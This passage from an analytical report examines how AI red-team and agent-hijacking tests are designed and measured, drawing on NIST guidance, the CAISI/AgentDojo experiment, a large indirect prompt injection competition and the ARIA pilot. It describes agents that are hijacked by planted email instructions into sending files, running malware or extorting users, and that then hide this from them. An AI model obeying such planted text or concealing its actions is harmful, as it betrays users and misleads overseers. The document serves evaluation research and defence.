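If all 300 attempts fail, the tester can't tell which row applies, because the correlation can only be estimated when some attempts succeed. The developer could estimate it by testing an earlier version or the model without its safeguards, though the correlation might differ in those tests. The cautious choice is to use the last row.

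Three hundred attempts with different goals are also less informative if the attacker uses the same disguise for all of them. The number of testers matters too. If all six testers in the invented exercise had failed, the upper limit on the share of similar testers who would succeed would be 39 percent, however many prompts each had sent. A standard that requires a confidence interval should therefore also require reporting the numbers of goals, attack methods and testers. None of these limits accounts for successful attacks that the grader overlooks.

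### An attacker who learns

Even when done correctly, this kind of calculation can give a badly wrong estimate of how likely a real attacker is to succeed. The formula treats attempts as random draws with a fixed chance of success. But when a person reads each refusal and changes the next request accordingly, the chance depends on what happened in earlier attempts.

An attacker might fail 400 times while working out what a filter reacts to, then succeed on half of all further attempts. If a test stops after 300 tries, it will find no successes however often it is repeated, and the tester will report an upper limit of 1 percent on the success rate each time. That limit is far too low for an attacker who keeps going. A test with a fixed list of prompts has the same problem, even if the list is very long, because nobody uses the replies to improve the next prompt.

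Also, if attackers find a goal they can achieve every time, they will keep pursuing it, so the test's average success rate across goals may be a poor predictor of the success rate a month after release.

One partial solution is to count whole campaigns instead of single attempts. A tester gets 80 hours, learns as much as possible in that time, and the entire effort counts as one success or one failure. The formula then works again, provided the campaigns are independent, but each observation takes much more work. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 299 failed campaigns, or nearly 24,000 hours, about 12 years for one full-time tester. Twenty failed campaigns would take 1,600 hours and leave the limit at 14 percent. Automated attackers could run many more campaigns, but if they all use the same program, they will probably miss the same weaknesses.

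Even then, the limit would not cover a criminal who works for six months or uses next year's models to help. This is a practical reason for the continuous monitoring and updating that NIST supported on mathematical grounds in June 2026.

### Red-teaming outside the scope

The network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, and the United States is a member of the network. The guide explicitly excludes safeguard and red-team testing, even the parts that can be automated, such as checking whether a model refuses a list of harmful requests. It also excludes studies of human uplift, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. The network may cover these areas in later publications. It started with automated capability tests because new outside evaluators are likely to run them first.

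The scope of NIST's draft is less definite. The draft covers automated benchmarks. According to its introduction, it focuses on capabilities, but many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. By this description, a fixed list of attack prompts that a program sends and scores would fit reasonably well, but two weeks of improvised attacks by a group of experts would not. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. The uplift draft of November 2026 is one of these, but NIST does not appear to have announced a counterpart for red-teaming.

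Some of the network's advice would still improve a red-team report. Evaluators should state whether the safeguards were on or off and why, and record any attempts to bypass them, including the methods and their effects. They should also keep full logs and report any sign that the model recognized the test, since this may change how it behaves.

The network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the test items to tune prompts and only the rest for the final result, so that evaluators don't fit their prompts to the questions they report on. This split tests whether an attack works on new goals. But a criminal who wants one particular thing will tune the attack on that goal, and a red team that never did the same would underestimate the danger. A standard therefore has to specify whether to test attacks on new goals or on the goals they were tuned for.

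### Keeping the test data secret

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that a developer may train its model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. In July 2026, NIST started a program called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) to prevent this. The program's road map (NIST, 2026) describes a "sequestered" environment in which NIST tests models on data that their developers have never seen. Organizations can voluntarily take part by contributing an unpublished dataset with a task, or by submitting a model.

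The program began with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases toward hundreds of tasks and datasets. The first tests are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST will initially focus on models that process images as well as text. A public leaderboard will list each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

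Red-teaming could use the same arrangement, although the road map does not mention attacks on safeguards. A developer that knows the attack prompts can train its model to refuse those and little else. If NIST held a secret set, it could run the same attacks on several companies' models and compare the results, which no company can credibly do for its competitors. The executive order of June 2026 goes further, with a classified benchmark.

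Keeping the prompts secret would not make the test represent an attacker who learns from earlier attempts, because the list would still be fixed. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the prompts are harmful, and harmless prompts have distorted published success rates before. NIST would need to give independent reviewers access to the set. It would also have to replace the prompts from time to time, especially if it tests models on the developers' own servers, where the developers could record them.

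### What the commenters wanted

Researchers from Princeton University argue that accuracy alone describes an AI agent poorly. They use "reliability" for a property of the agent, not of the test, and divide it into four parts: whether the agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes in its instructions or surroundings, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures cause. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary, and they used few benchmarks.

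They want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement instead of an optional setting, and to recommend that evaluators report the worst outcomes and the range of severity as well as the average. Both suggestions apply to red-teaming with little change. An attack success rate counts a vague hint and a complete plan equally if both pass the threshold, so a model with fewer but much worse failures can look safer than one with more frequent, milder failures.

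The researchers also found, in a customer-service benchmark, that scoring errors can affect some measures differently from others. Some of the benchmark's answer keys were wrong, so agents that had confidently solved a task appeared overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, nearly all the agents' scores for predicting their own failures improved.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, and 17 other organizations objected mainly to the scope of NIST's draft guidance. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), they describe trying the guidance on language models that recommend homes to buyers, to see whether the models steered people toward different areas by race. NFHA concluded that the most important decisions came in the first stage, when evaluators choose what to measure, because a carefully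 run test can still miss discrimination if the evaluators haven't decided to look for it.

The letter's signatories want NIST to make tests for discrimination an explicit part of evaluations in areas such as housing, lending and employment. Parts of the letter ask NIST to "require" this, but voluntary guidelines can only recommend it. The signatories also want evaluators in these areas to use human review, red-teaming and field testing alongside benchmarks. People who read NFHA's raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that its automated scoring had missed.

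Field testing is especially important for this kind of harm. A red team that imitates criminals may never notice that a chatbot steers an ordinary homebuyer away from certain neighborhoods, since the buyer isn't trying to misuse anything. NFHA also warns that a company may withdraw the model that serves as the grader, which would break the test. A developer repeating a red-team exercise a year later has the same problem, and should keep enough of the original responses to check whether a replacement grader grades them the same way.

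## NIST's tests of whether AI agents can be hijacked

Two studies involving the US AI center show how far tests that use a fixed list of attacks can underestimate the threat from attackers who learn from their failures. Both concern AI agents that do tasks such as answering email, booking travel or repairing code.

In agent hijacking, a form of "indirect prompt injection", an attacker only has to leave instructions in text that an AI agent will read. For example, a dentist might ask an agent to summarize the day's email, which includes a message that looks like an advertisement but contains a line telling the agent to forward the patient files to a stranger. The agent may send the files because it receives the dentist's request and the advertisement as one body of text and can't reliably tell instructions from information. The user is therefore the victim, unlike in the earlier examples,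 where the person typing to the chatbot was the attacker.

### The experiment of January 2025

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US AI center CAISI, describes an experiment that CAISI ran with its UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute. They used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. In each test, the user gives the agent a harmless task, and the agent comes across hidden instructions to do something harmful.

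The framework's original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), presents 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, and describes the attacks as relatively simple. A program checks whether the harmful action took place, such as money leaving the account. This avoids many of the errors that language models make as graders. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the framework also checks whether the agent can do the harmful task when a user openly asks for it. Otherwise, testers might mistake an agent that can't steal files for one that resists attacks.

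The center's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and extending it. They added three kinds of harmful task: running a program from an untrusted address, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer; sending large amounts of the user's data to a stranger; and sending a personalized phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often carried out each kind. The center published the improved framework for others to use.

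The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models in AgentDojo's results. The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red-teamers from the two institutes then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time.

The testers developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and measured success on the rest, so the 81 percent success rate does not come from fitting the attacks to the tasks used to measure it. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. Holding back some of the users' tasks suits this threat because a hijacker knows what the agent should steal but usually doesn't know what its user will have asked it to do.

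Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 81 percent figure doesn't show how vulnerable current agents are. The experiment matters for its method. This version of the model resisted the known attacks much better than the previous version, so a developer using only the old list would have seen real progress and concluded that the problem was nearly under control. The list accurately measured resistance only to the attacks it contained.

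However, CAISI does not report how many people developed the new attacks, how long they took or how many failed attacks they discarded. An 81 percent success rate would mean the model was much weaker if the attacks took an afternoon to develop than if they took three months.

### Results by task and by number of attempts

The center also looked at five harmful tasks separately. The attacks tried to make the agent send a harmless email to a stranger, run a malicious program, pass on a login code, send personalized phishing emails, or extort the user by copying the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task.

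The average gives equal weight to sending a harmless email and running a malicious program. Running the program was more worrying, because those attacks often succeeded and one success could enable many others. Attempts to steal large amounts of data succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring them for that reason. Two agents could have the same average even if one only sends stray emails and the other runs malware, so a standard should require a separate result for each task.

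When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If every case had a 57 percent chance per attempt, the repetition formula would give a success rate of nearly 100 percent after 25 attempts. But in about a fifth of the cases, the attack failed every time. Even a 10 percent chance per attempt would have produced at least one success in 93 percent of cases, so the chance was probably lower than that in most of the cases where the attack never worked. A hijacker would need a different attack to succeed in those cases.

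### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a much larger test that followed in late 2025. The security company Gray Swan ran it as a three-week competition on its website, with sponsorship from the UK institute and several AI developers. People with any level of experience could enter, and 464 competed for $40,000 in prizes. The prizes averaged about $86 per participant, far less than a criminal could hope to steal with a working attack.

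The participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which the agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, the attacker uses a fake marketing email to try to make an email assistant mark an urgent contract message as read, so that the user misses the deadline. The organizers gave the models false names, different for each participant, so that nobody could single out a particular company's model.

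An attack usually had to pass two checks to count as a success. A program checked that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on whether it hid this from the user. The reply had to score above 7. The organizers based this threshold on earlier competitions, such as the one in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), and did not tune it on the new data. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

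Participants made 271,588 attempts, chose 67,634 of them for grading and succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 percent of attempts and 12.8 percent of graded submissions. They hijacked every model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, they hijacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios and Opus in 13.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded on Gemini nearly twice as often. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the science score and the attack success rate was weak and could easily have arisen by chance. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more.

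Requiring the agent to hide the attack roughly doubles the gap between the two models' rates, from about eightfold to about 17-fold. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply hid the attack in about half of those cases. Opus hid the attack in only 24 percent of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took that action in roughly 2 percent of attempts. A standard should require both the rate of all harmful actions and the rate of hidden ones, because telling the dentist afterward doesn't undo the harm if the agent has already sent the patient files to a stranger.

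Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its model performed best. The false names prevented participants from favoring that model, but the choice of scenarios could still have been biased. Other developers also helped with the design, which probably reduces this risk without removing it. The models are now a year old, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did much better in a later test than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

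### Finding an attack and reusing it

The 0.5 percent success rate against Opus, or about one success per 200 attempts, mostly measures how hard it was to find a working attack. When the organizers later repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally defeated, at least half worked again. A criminal who found a working attack would send it to thousands of people.

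To test how well attacks carry over from one model to another, the organizers also selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had defeated Opus succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. Attacks rarely carried over in the other direction. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0 percent of the time on Opus and 1 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

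This asymmetry is a problem for anyone who compiles a list of attacks. A tester who had collected the 276 selected attacks on Qwen and run them against Opus would have reported that Opus was practically immune, although participants had hijacked it in more than a third of the scenarios. A list made from attacks on strong models would be a harder test, but it would be short, since only 44 of the 2,679 attacks were on Opus.

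The choice of attacks can change how the models rank. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest attack success rate. On the selected attacks, its rate was 45 percent, compared with 53 percent for Qwen and 51 percent for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Neither ranking is wrong, but the second partly reflects which models the selected attacks came from.

Fixed lists of attacks are unreliable for testing defenses as well as models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that two defenses held the success rates of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to as low as 1 percent, but a search that adapted to each defense succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US AI center CAISI, gives this weakness as a main reason for holding competitions, since real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to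 their target.

A fixed list of attacks is still useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. But a standard meant to measure resistance to attackers has to specify who searches for new attacks, what they know about the target and how much effort they may put in.

### How large a budget

The number of attempts can decide a test's result. If each attempt has an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, a test that stops after 200 attempts has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing. With more than 10,000 attempts, at least one success is almost certain. In the competition, successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout.

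If agents had to withstand every attack, most would therefore pass a test with few attempts and none would pass a test with many. Reporting how many attacks succeeded after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts would be more informative. A developer could then compare these numbers with how many attempts a real attacker could make.

Some researchers already set an exact limit on the attacker's attempts. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, sees a specified kind of feedback after each one, and refines the attack separately for each defense. Another laboratory could repeat this procedure closely. But that limit is low. At the average rate for Opus in the competition, ten attempts would all fail 95 percent of the time, although an automated search for a different kind of attack may do better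 or worse.

### Whether a search can be repeated

One objection to an open-ended search is that nobody can repeat it. A fixed list of attacks gives nearly the same figure when run twice, but human attackers perform differently from day to day, learn from one another and may never think of the same trick again. The competition partly supports this objection. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, so the effective number of attackers was much smaller than 464. One participant contributed all 63 versions of an attack that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not taken part, several models might have looked safer.

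The usual reply is that testers can repeat the procedure with the same budget even if they can't repeat the individual attacks. To make this possible, the report has to describe the procedure and the budget.

| What another team would need to know | Experiment of January 2025 | Public competition |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Red-teamers from two government institutes; number not reported | 464 volunteers competing for $40,000 |
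| Time | Not reported | Three weeks |
| Attempts | Not reported | 271,588 |
| Information | The identity of the model and a sample of the users' tasks | The earlier conversation, the harmful action to aim for and the agent's replies, but not the model's name |
| Definition of success | The harmful action | The harmful action and, in most scenarios, its concealment |

By this measure, the competition is much easier to repeat than the experiment. Gray Swan has repeated it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. But repeating the competition doesn't necessarily reproduce its results. The organizers planned new scenarios and the latest models for each round, so a change in the success rate could come from the models, the scenarios or the participants. Keeping two or three old models and a few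 secret scenarios in every round would help separate these causes.

The reply is stronger for comparisons within one competition. The order of the models stayed largely the same throughout. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers. This suggests that the ranking does not depend heavily on who attacked which model, though all the models faced the same small group of experts.

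The US AI center could test this more directly with the competition data it was due to receive. It could randomly split the participants in half, as if two teams had followed the same standard, and calculate the attack success rate against each model for each half. If the halves agreed on the models' ranking but not on the rates, a standard could use such searches to compare models but not to set a maximum rate for release.

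Others can also check the weaknesses a search finds without repeating the whole search. If an attack works half the time, five more tries have a 97 percent chance of reproducing it at least once, so an outside reviewer could confirm most reported weaknesses in a day. A failure to find any weakness is much harder to confirm, and the budget matters most in that case.

A test with a specified budget can still be unrealistic. In the competition, the attackers knew more about the conversation than real hijackers usually do, and the organizers asked for filters outside the models to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore consider the success rates an upper bound for attacks that get only one chance. That holds only if real hijackers are no more skilled or persistent than the participants. The competition also did not include attacks that unfold over several exchanges, which may succeed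 more often.

### What NIST asked and what has followed

In January 2026 CAISI, the US AI center, asked the public for advice on the security of AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers hijacking, deliberately planted weaknesses ("backdoors") and agents that cause harm without any attacker. It excludes the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. The questions fall into five groups: threats, protective practices, security assessment, control of the agent's surroundings, and other considerations such as research priorities. Comments were due by March 9.

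The questions on assessment are the most relevant to red-teaming. The center asked how developers could find weaknesses during development, how to assess the security of a particular agent, and what information model developers should give companies that build agents with their models. It also asked which disclosures could create new weaknesses, a concern when a red-team report contains working attacks. None of the questions directly concerns the size of the red team, the number of attempts or the search budget.

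*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are slowing the adoption of agents. Commenters also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They suggested that the government offer practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

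According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others argued for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model, so that this protection would not depend on the model's judgment. A rule could, for example, stop the dentist's agent from sending patient files to any new address, even if an email contained instructions to do so. Testing would also be easier, because a tester can check a simple rule thoroughly without searching for clever wording. But the rules would block only the actions that somebody had thought to forbid, so a red team would still have to attack the agent as a whole.

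Later guidance has mostly dealt with other parts of the problem. In February, NIST promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead" and support for industry-led standards in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. The incident guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October defines an incident as something the agent does without instructions from its operator or an adversary, so the definition excludes an ordinary hijacking.

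NIST's November draft on attack vocabulary is closer to the subject. It includes a new index of attacks on agents, and two of its five authors, Hamin and Davies, also worked on the competition paper. As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published guidance on testing agents against hijacking that specifies a required search, a budget or a number of attempts.

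## Exercises with human testers, and how their instructions change the result

Two red teams allowed the same number of hours and attempts may still find different flaws if their organizers recruited different people or told them to look for different things. In fall 2024, NIST piloted a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to try out a way of combining several kinds of testing. Five organizations submitted seven AI applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

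### Three ways to test a meal planner

Each application did one or more of three tasks. "TV Spoilers" discussed a series without giving away the plot, "Meal Planner" suggested meals that fit the user's diet, and "Pathfinder" gave travel advice. In the pilot report, NIST (2025) explains that these tasks were proxies: plot twists stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, ignored diets for problems such as harmful bias, and invented landmarks for confident falsehoods in general. Spoilers are probably easier to elicit than weapons advice, because developers train models much harder to withhold weapons advice, so a leaked ending is weak evidence that a model would leak anything dangerous.

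NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, usually a single engineer ran a fixed script, such as eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for people with various diets and budgets. In red-teaming, people tried to break the application's guardrails, the rules about what it may tell the user. In field testing, people used the application as ordinary customers would, until they had the information they wanted.

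The red-teamers' instructions included examples, such as getting Pathfinder to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Under the same instructions, a tester could succeed by getting the TV application either to reveal an ending or to withhold harmless information, such as which other shows the actors had appeared in. These are opposite failures, and fixing one often makes the other worse, so a standard should require a separate count for each.

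Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes a process of training, a written scheme, feedback and calibration, and a quality check. Before calibration, the annotators recorded 185 guardrail violations, 445 non-violations and 111 cases they couldn't decide. The calibrated set contains 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Violations therefore fell from 29 to 18 percent of definite verdicts, but the calibrated set is much smaller, so part of the fall may come from a different mix of dialogues.

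### What red-teamers and ordinary users found

In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain how NIST turned the annotations and the testers' questionnaires into scores. The published scores cover three of the applications and draw on 196 annotated sessions, 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. For each of the three testing levels, NIST converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It then calculated one score from the annotators' answers and one from the testers' answers, and averaged the two. An application's overall score is its worst score across the three levels.

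| Application | Score | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | All questions | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Pathfinder | Guardrail violations only | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| TV Spoilers | All questions | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| TV Spoilers | Guardrail violations only | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal Planner | All questions | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| Meal Planner | Guardrail violations only | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

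NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because each did a different task. Within each application, annotators found more guardrail violations in the red-teamers' dialogues than in the field testers', as expected, since the red-teamers were trying to cause them.

Less predictably, TV Spoilers got a worse overall score in field testing than in red-teaming. Ordinary users gave it only middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which the red-teamers' questionnaire didn't cover. The field testers also gave the application a perfect 0.0 for not revealing spoilers, while annotators scored the field-test dialogues at 3.26 for violations. The application may have withheld harmless information, which a user would experience as an unhelpful answer, or people who haven't seen a series may not always recognize a spoiler. In either case, asking users whether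 a safeguard failed is a poor substitute for having annotators check the dialogues.

Meal Planner did worst on the scripted prompts. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. They also note that the high scores came from small samples.

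### How far to trust the scores

The scoring is too coarse for some of these differences to mean much. On a seven-point questionnaire, one step equals 1.67 points on NIST's scale. If the typical field tester had rated TV Spoilers one step better for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, its field-test score would have been 3.46, slightly better than its red-team score, instead of 4.29.

The question about superfluous information appears not to distinguish between the applications. All three scored 4.69 in red-teaming and 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Three applications with different tasks are unlikely to be that similar. The annotators made only 65 annotations in this category, so the scores probably reflect the measuring method more than the applications.

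The overall score also depends on how the three levels are combined. Meal Planner's 6.30 is its score on the short script, its worst level, whereas averaging all three would have given 4.16. Using the worst level is the cautious choice for safety, but here it bases the overall score on the smallest sample alone.

NIST concludes that the pilot showed how to combine very different kinds of evidence in one transparent measure. It plans to weight some questions more than others, calculate the uncertainty in the scores and, before testing starts, match the questions to the quality it wants to measure. In the pilot, it matched them after testing. Greenberg and colleagues say that the scores can describe a model but should not be used to rank models until they include uncertainty, and that the measure still needs formal validation. NIST's *Search Publications by* lists a planning manual for ARIA-style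 evaluations, dated September 18, 2026. NIST doesn't use ARIA to certify products, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports.

### One attacker, 45 sets of instructions

ARIA's red-teamers and field testers had different instructions, but they were also different people, so the pilot can't show how much the instructions alone mattered. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* isolates the effect of instructions by giving different ones to the same automated attacker.

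The researchers began by reviewing 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. They studied the instructions and did not reanalyze the results. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some did not explain what counts as harmful, while others gave detailed criteria for many categories. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and incentives ranged from prize money to appeals to help make AI safer. The paper groups these differences into 13 dimensions.

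The researchers based the simulations on instructions from five real exercises with human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set of instructions for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the three levels might be physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life through a particular poison.

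The attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attack prompts for each set and refined them with a standard automated method. The researchers used the prompts against five models with public weights. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another language model scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
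|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The most effective level of detail in the instructions depended on the type of harm. The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, with a success rate of 22.7 percent, while the broadest worked best for physical harm and loss of autonomy. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9 percent of the time, but only 5.3 percent succeeded when the instructions named the poison, probably because the model has stronger safeguards on that subject. A red team told to test only the gravest danger could therefore correctly report strong safeguards but miss weaker ones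 against related harms.

The researchers compared the effects of the instructions and the target model using a mixed model, like the one NIST recommends for benchmarks. A typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by 1.24. If the success rate started at 17 percent, the first change would raise it to about 21 percent and the second to about 20 percent. The researchers conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. Their data support this, but changing the kind of harm changes more than the wording of the instructions. An exercise on poisons and one on emotional manipulation test different safeguards, so identical results would be surprising.

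The evidence about wording is weaker than one would expect from 20,812 results. The researchers assigned the level of detail experimentally, but whether the instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from. Comparing instructions with and without these features therefore means comparing a few organizations' instructions, which differ in many other ways. The effect of length is also unstable, since long instructions did slightly better than short ones in the raw figures but worse after adjusting for other differences. The main patterns did recur when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and, separately, as the target.

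The paper recommends publishing the instructions with the results. If the full text could help attackers, testers should at least describe the instructions along the 13 dimensions, including how narrowly they specified the harm, whether they included examples and definitions, what they prohibited, how much time testers had and what testers stood to gain. The researchers also warn that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms its instructions didn't mention.

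### Can simulated testers stand in for people?

The researchers themselves say simulations are no substitute for research with human participants. Language models react to meaningless formatting that people would mostly ignore, and the simulations left out things that affect people, such as money, boredom and the chance to ask the organizer what an instruction means.

Some of the findings should carry over to human testers better than others. If a model especially resists questions about one poison, it will also resist them when a person asks. But the researchers suggest that definitions of harm may have lowered the success rate by triggering safety refusals in the model acting as tester. Human testers don't have trained refusals, and a clear definition might help them by showing what to aim for.

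An exercise like ARIA could test this directly by randomly giving half its red-teamers a different set of instructions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for examples (14.4 against 21.7 percent), it would need about 430 independent attempts with each set. Attempts by the same person are not independent, so the number needed would be higher, but an exercise with hundreds of participants could reach it. Until someone does this, simulations can cheaply show which parts of the instructions deserve a human trial.

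### How the CAMLIS exercise chose its testers

ARIA's red-teaming also served as a qualifying round for a second exercise, held in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe both in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that organized the exercises, so they have an interest in showing that the approach works.

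Any US resident aged 18 or older could enter the online qualifier, and 457 people enrolled. The organizers wanted a broad group because they thought developers' own teams were too uniform and relied too much on the developers' categories of harm. The qualifier was a "capture-the-flag" contest in which participants tried to produce as many violations as they could. The organizers then chose the CAMLIS testers from the 30 highest scorers.

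This selection is reasonable if the aim is to find strong attackers, and it fits NIST's advice to choose a team for its ability to succeed. But the scoring rule also affected who made the team. If every violation counts equally, a participant who spends ten hours collecting 20 minor spoilers is likely to qualify, while one who spends the same time uncovering a single serious flaw is not. The contest also selected people who were good at tricking text chatbots about television, food and travel, whereas the CAMLIS targets were office software, including a text-to-video program and one that answered questions about documents. The team could therefore be less varied than the pool of entrants.

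The instructions also limited the findings at CAMLIS, where two teams looked for violations in six risk categories taken from NIST's guidance on generative AI. But the organizers asked the testers to judge how useful the categories were, which could reveal gaps in the list. The companies that owned the four targets had applied to take part, so the exercise could not show how less willing companies' products would have done.

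The teams found 139 new ways around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The full results have not been published, reportedly for political reasons. Without them, outsiders can't tell how serious the flaws were, how many attempts they took or when the organizers counted two similar tricks as one. A rule that rewards every variation will produce a larger number than one that rewards only new methods, even if the testers do the same work.

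Recruitment can also widen the range of problems that testers find. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran an exercise on bias across nine countries and languages. A team that spoke only English could not have done this work.

### Testing the model or the whole system

All these exercises attacked existing systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that this is too late and too narrow. The practice began with Prussian war games in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and armies and intelligence agencies later used it to challenge their own plans and assumptions. According to the paper, AI companies have kept the attacks but lost much of this wider purpose. They look for flaws in the model and overlook failures that arise when models, users and organizations interact.

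For example, a meal planner might handle nut allergies perfectly. If a supermarket builds it into a delivery app that replaces out-of-stock ingredients, the app could replace sunflower butter with peanut butter and put an allergic customer in the hospital. Testing the planner and the app separately would not reveal a flaw in either.

The paper therefore proposes both "micro-level" red-teaming, which attacks the model, and "macro-level" red-teaming, which examines the whole system through seven stages, from the original idea to retirement. At the start, the team asks whether the problem needs AI. During design, it asks how parts might interact unexpectedly, whether users might rely on the system too much and how the system should indicate uncertainty. Lawyers, managers and specialists in the field take part as well as engineers.

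A developer could reply that testers can't observe real use before a model is released. The company that trains a model may not know that a supermarket will use it, let alone what the supermarket's software does when sunflower butter is out of stock. The paper partly concedes this. It says that no amount of testing before deployment can anticipate every problem, and it calls for continued monitoring.

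Field testing partly answers the reply. As *Reality Check* (2025) describes it, researchers observe people using a system over several sessions, under semi-controlled conditions, to learn what happens in regular use. ARIA's field testers revealed dissatisfaction with TV Spoilers that its red team was not asked about. But small field tests miss rare problems. A problem that affects one user in 100 has an 83 percent chance of affecting none of 19 testers.

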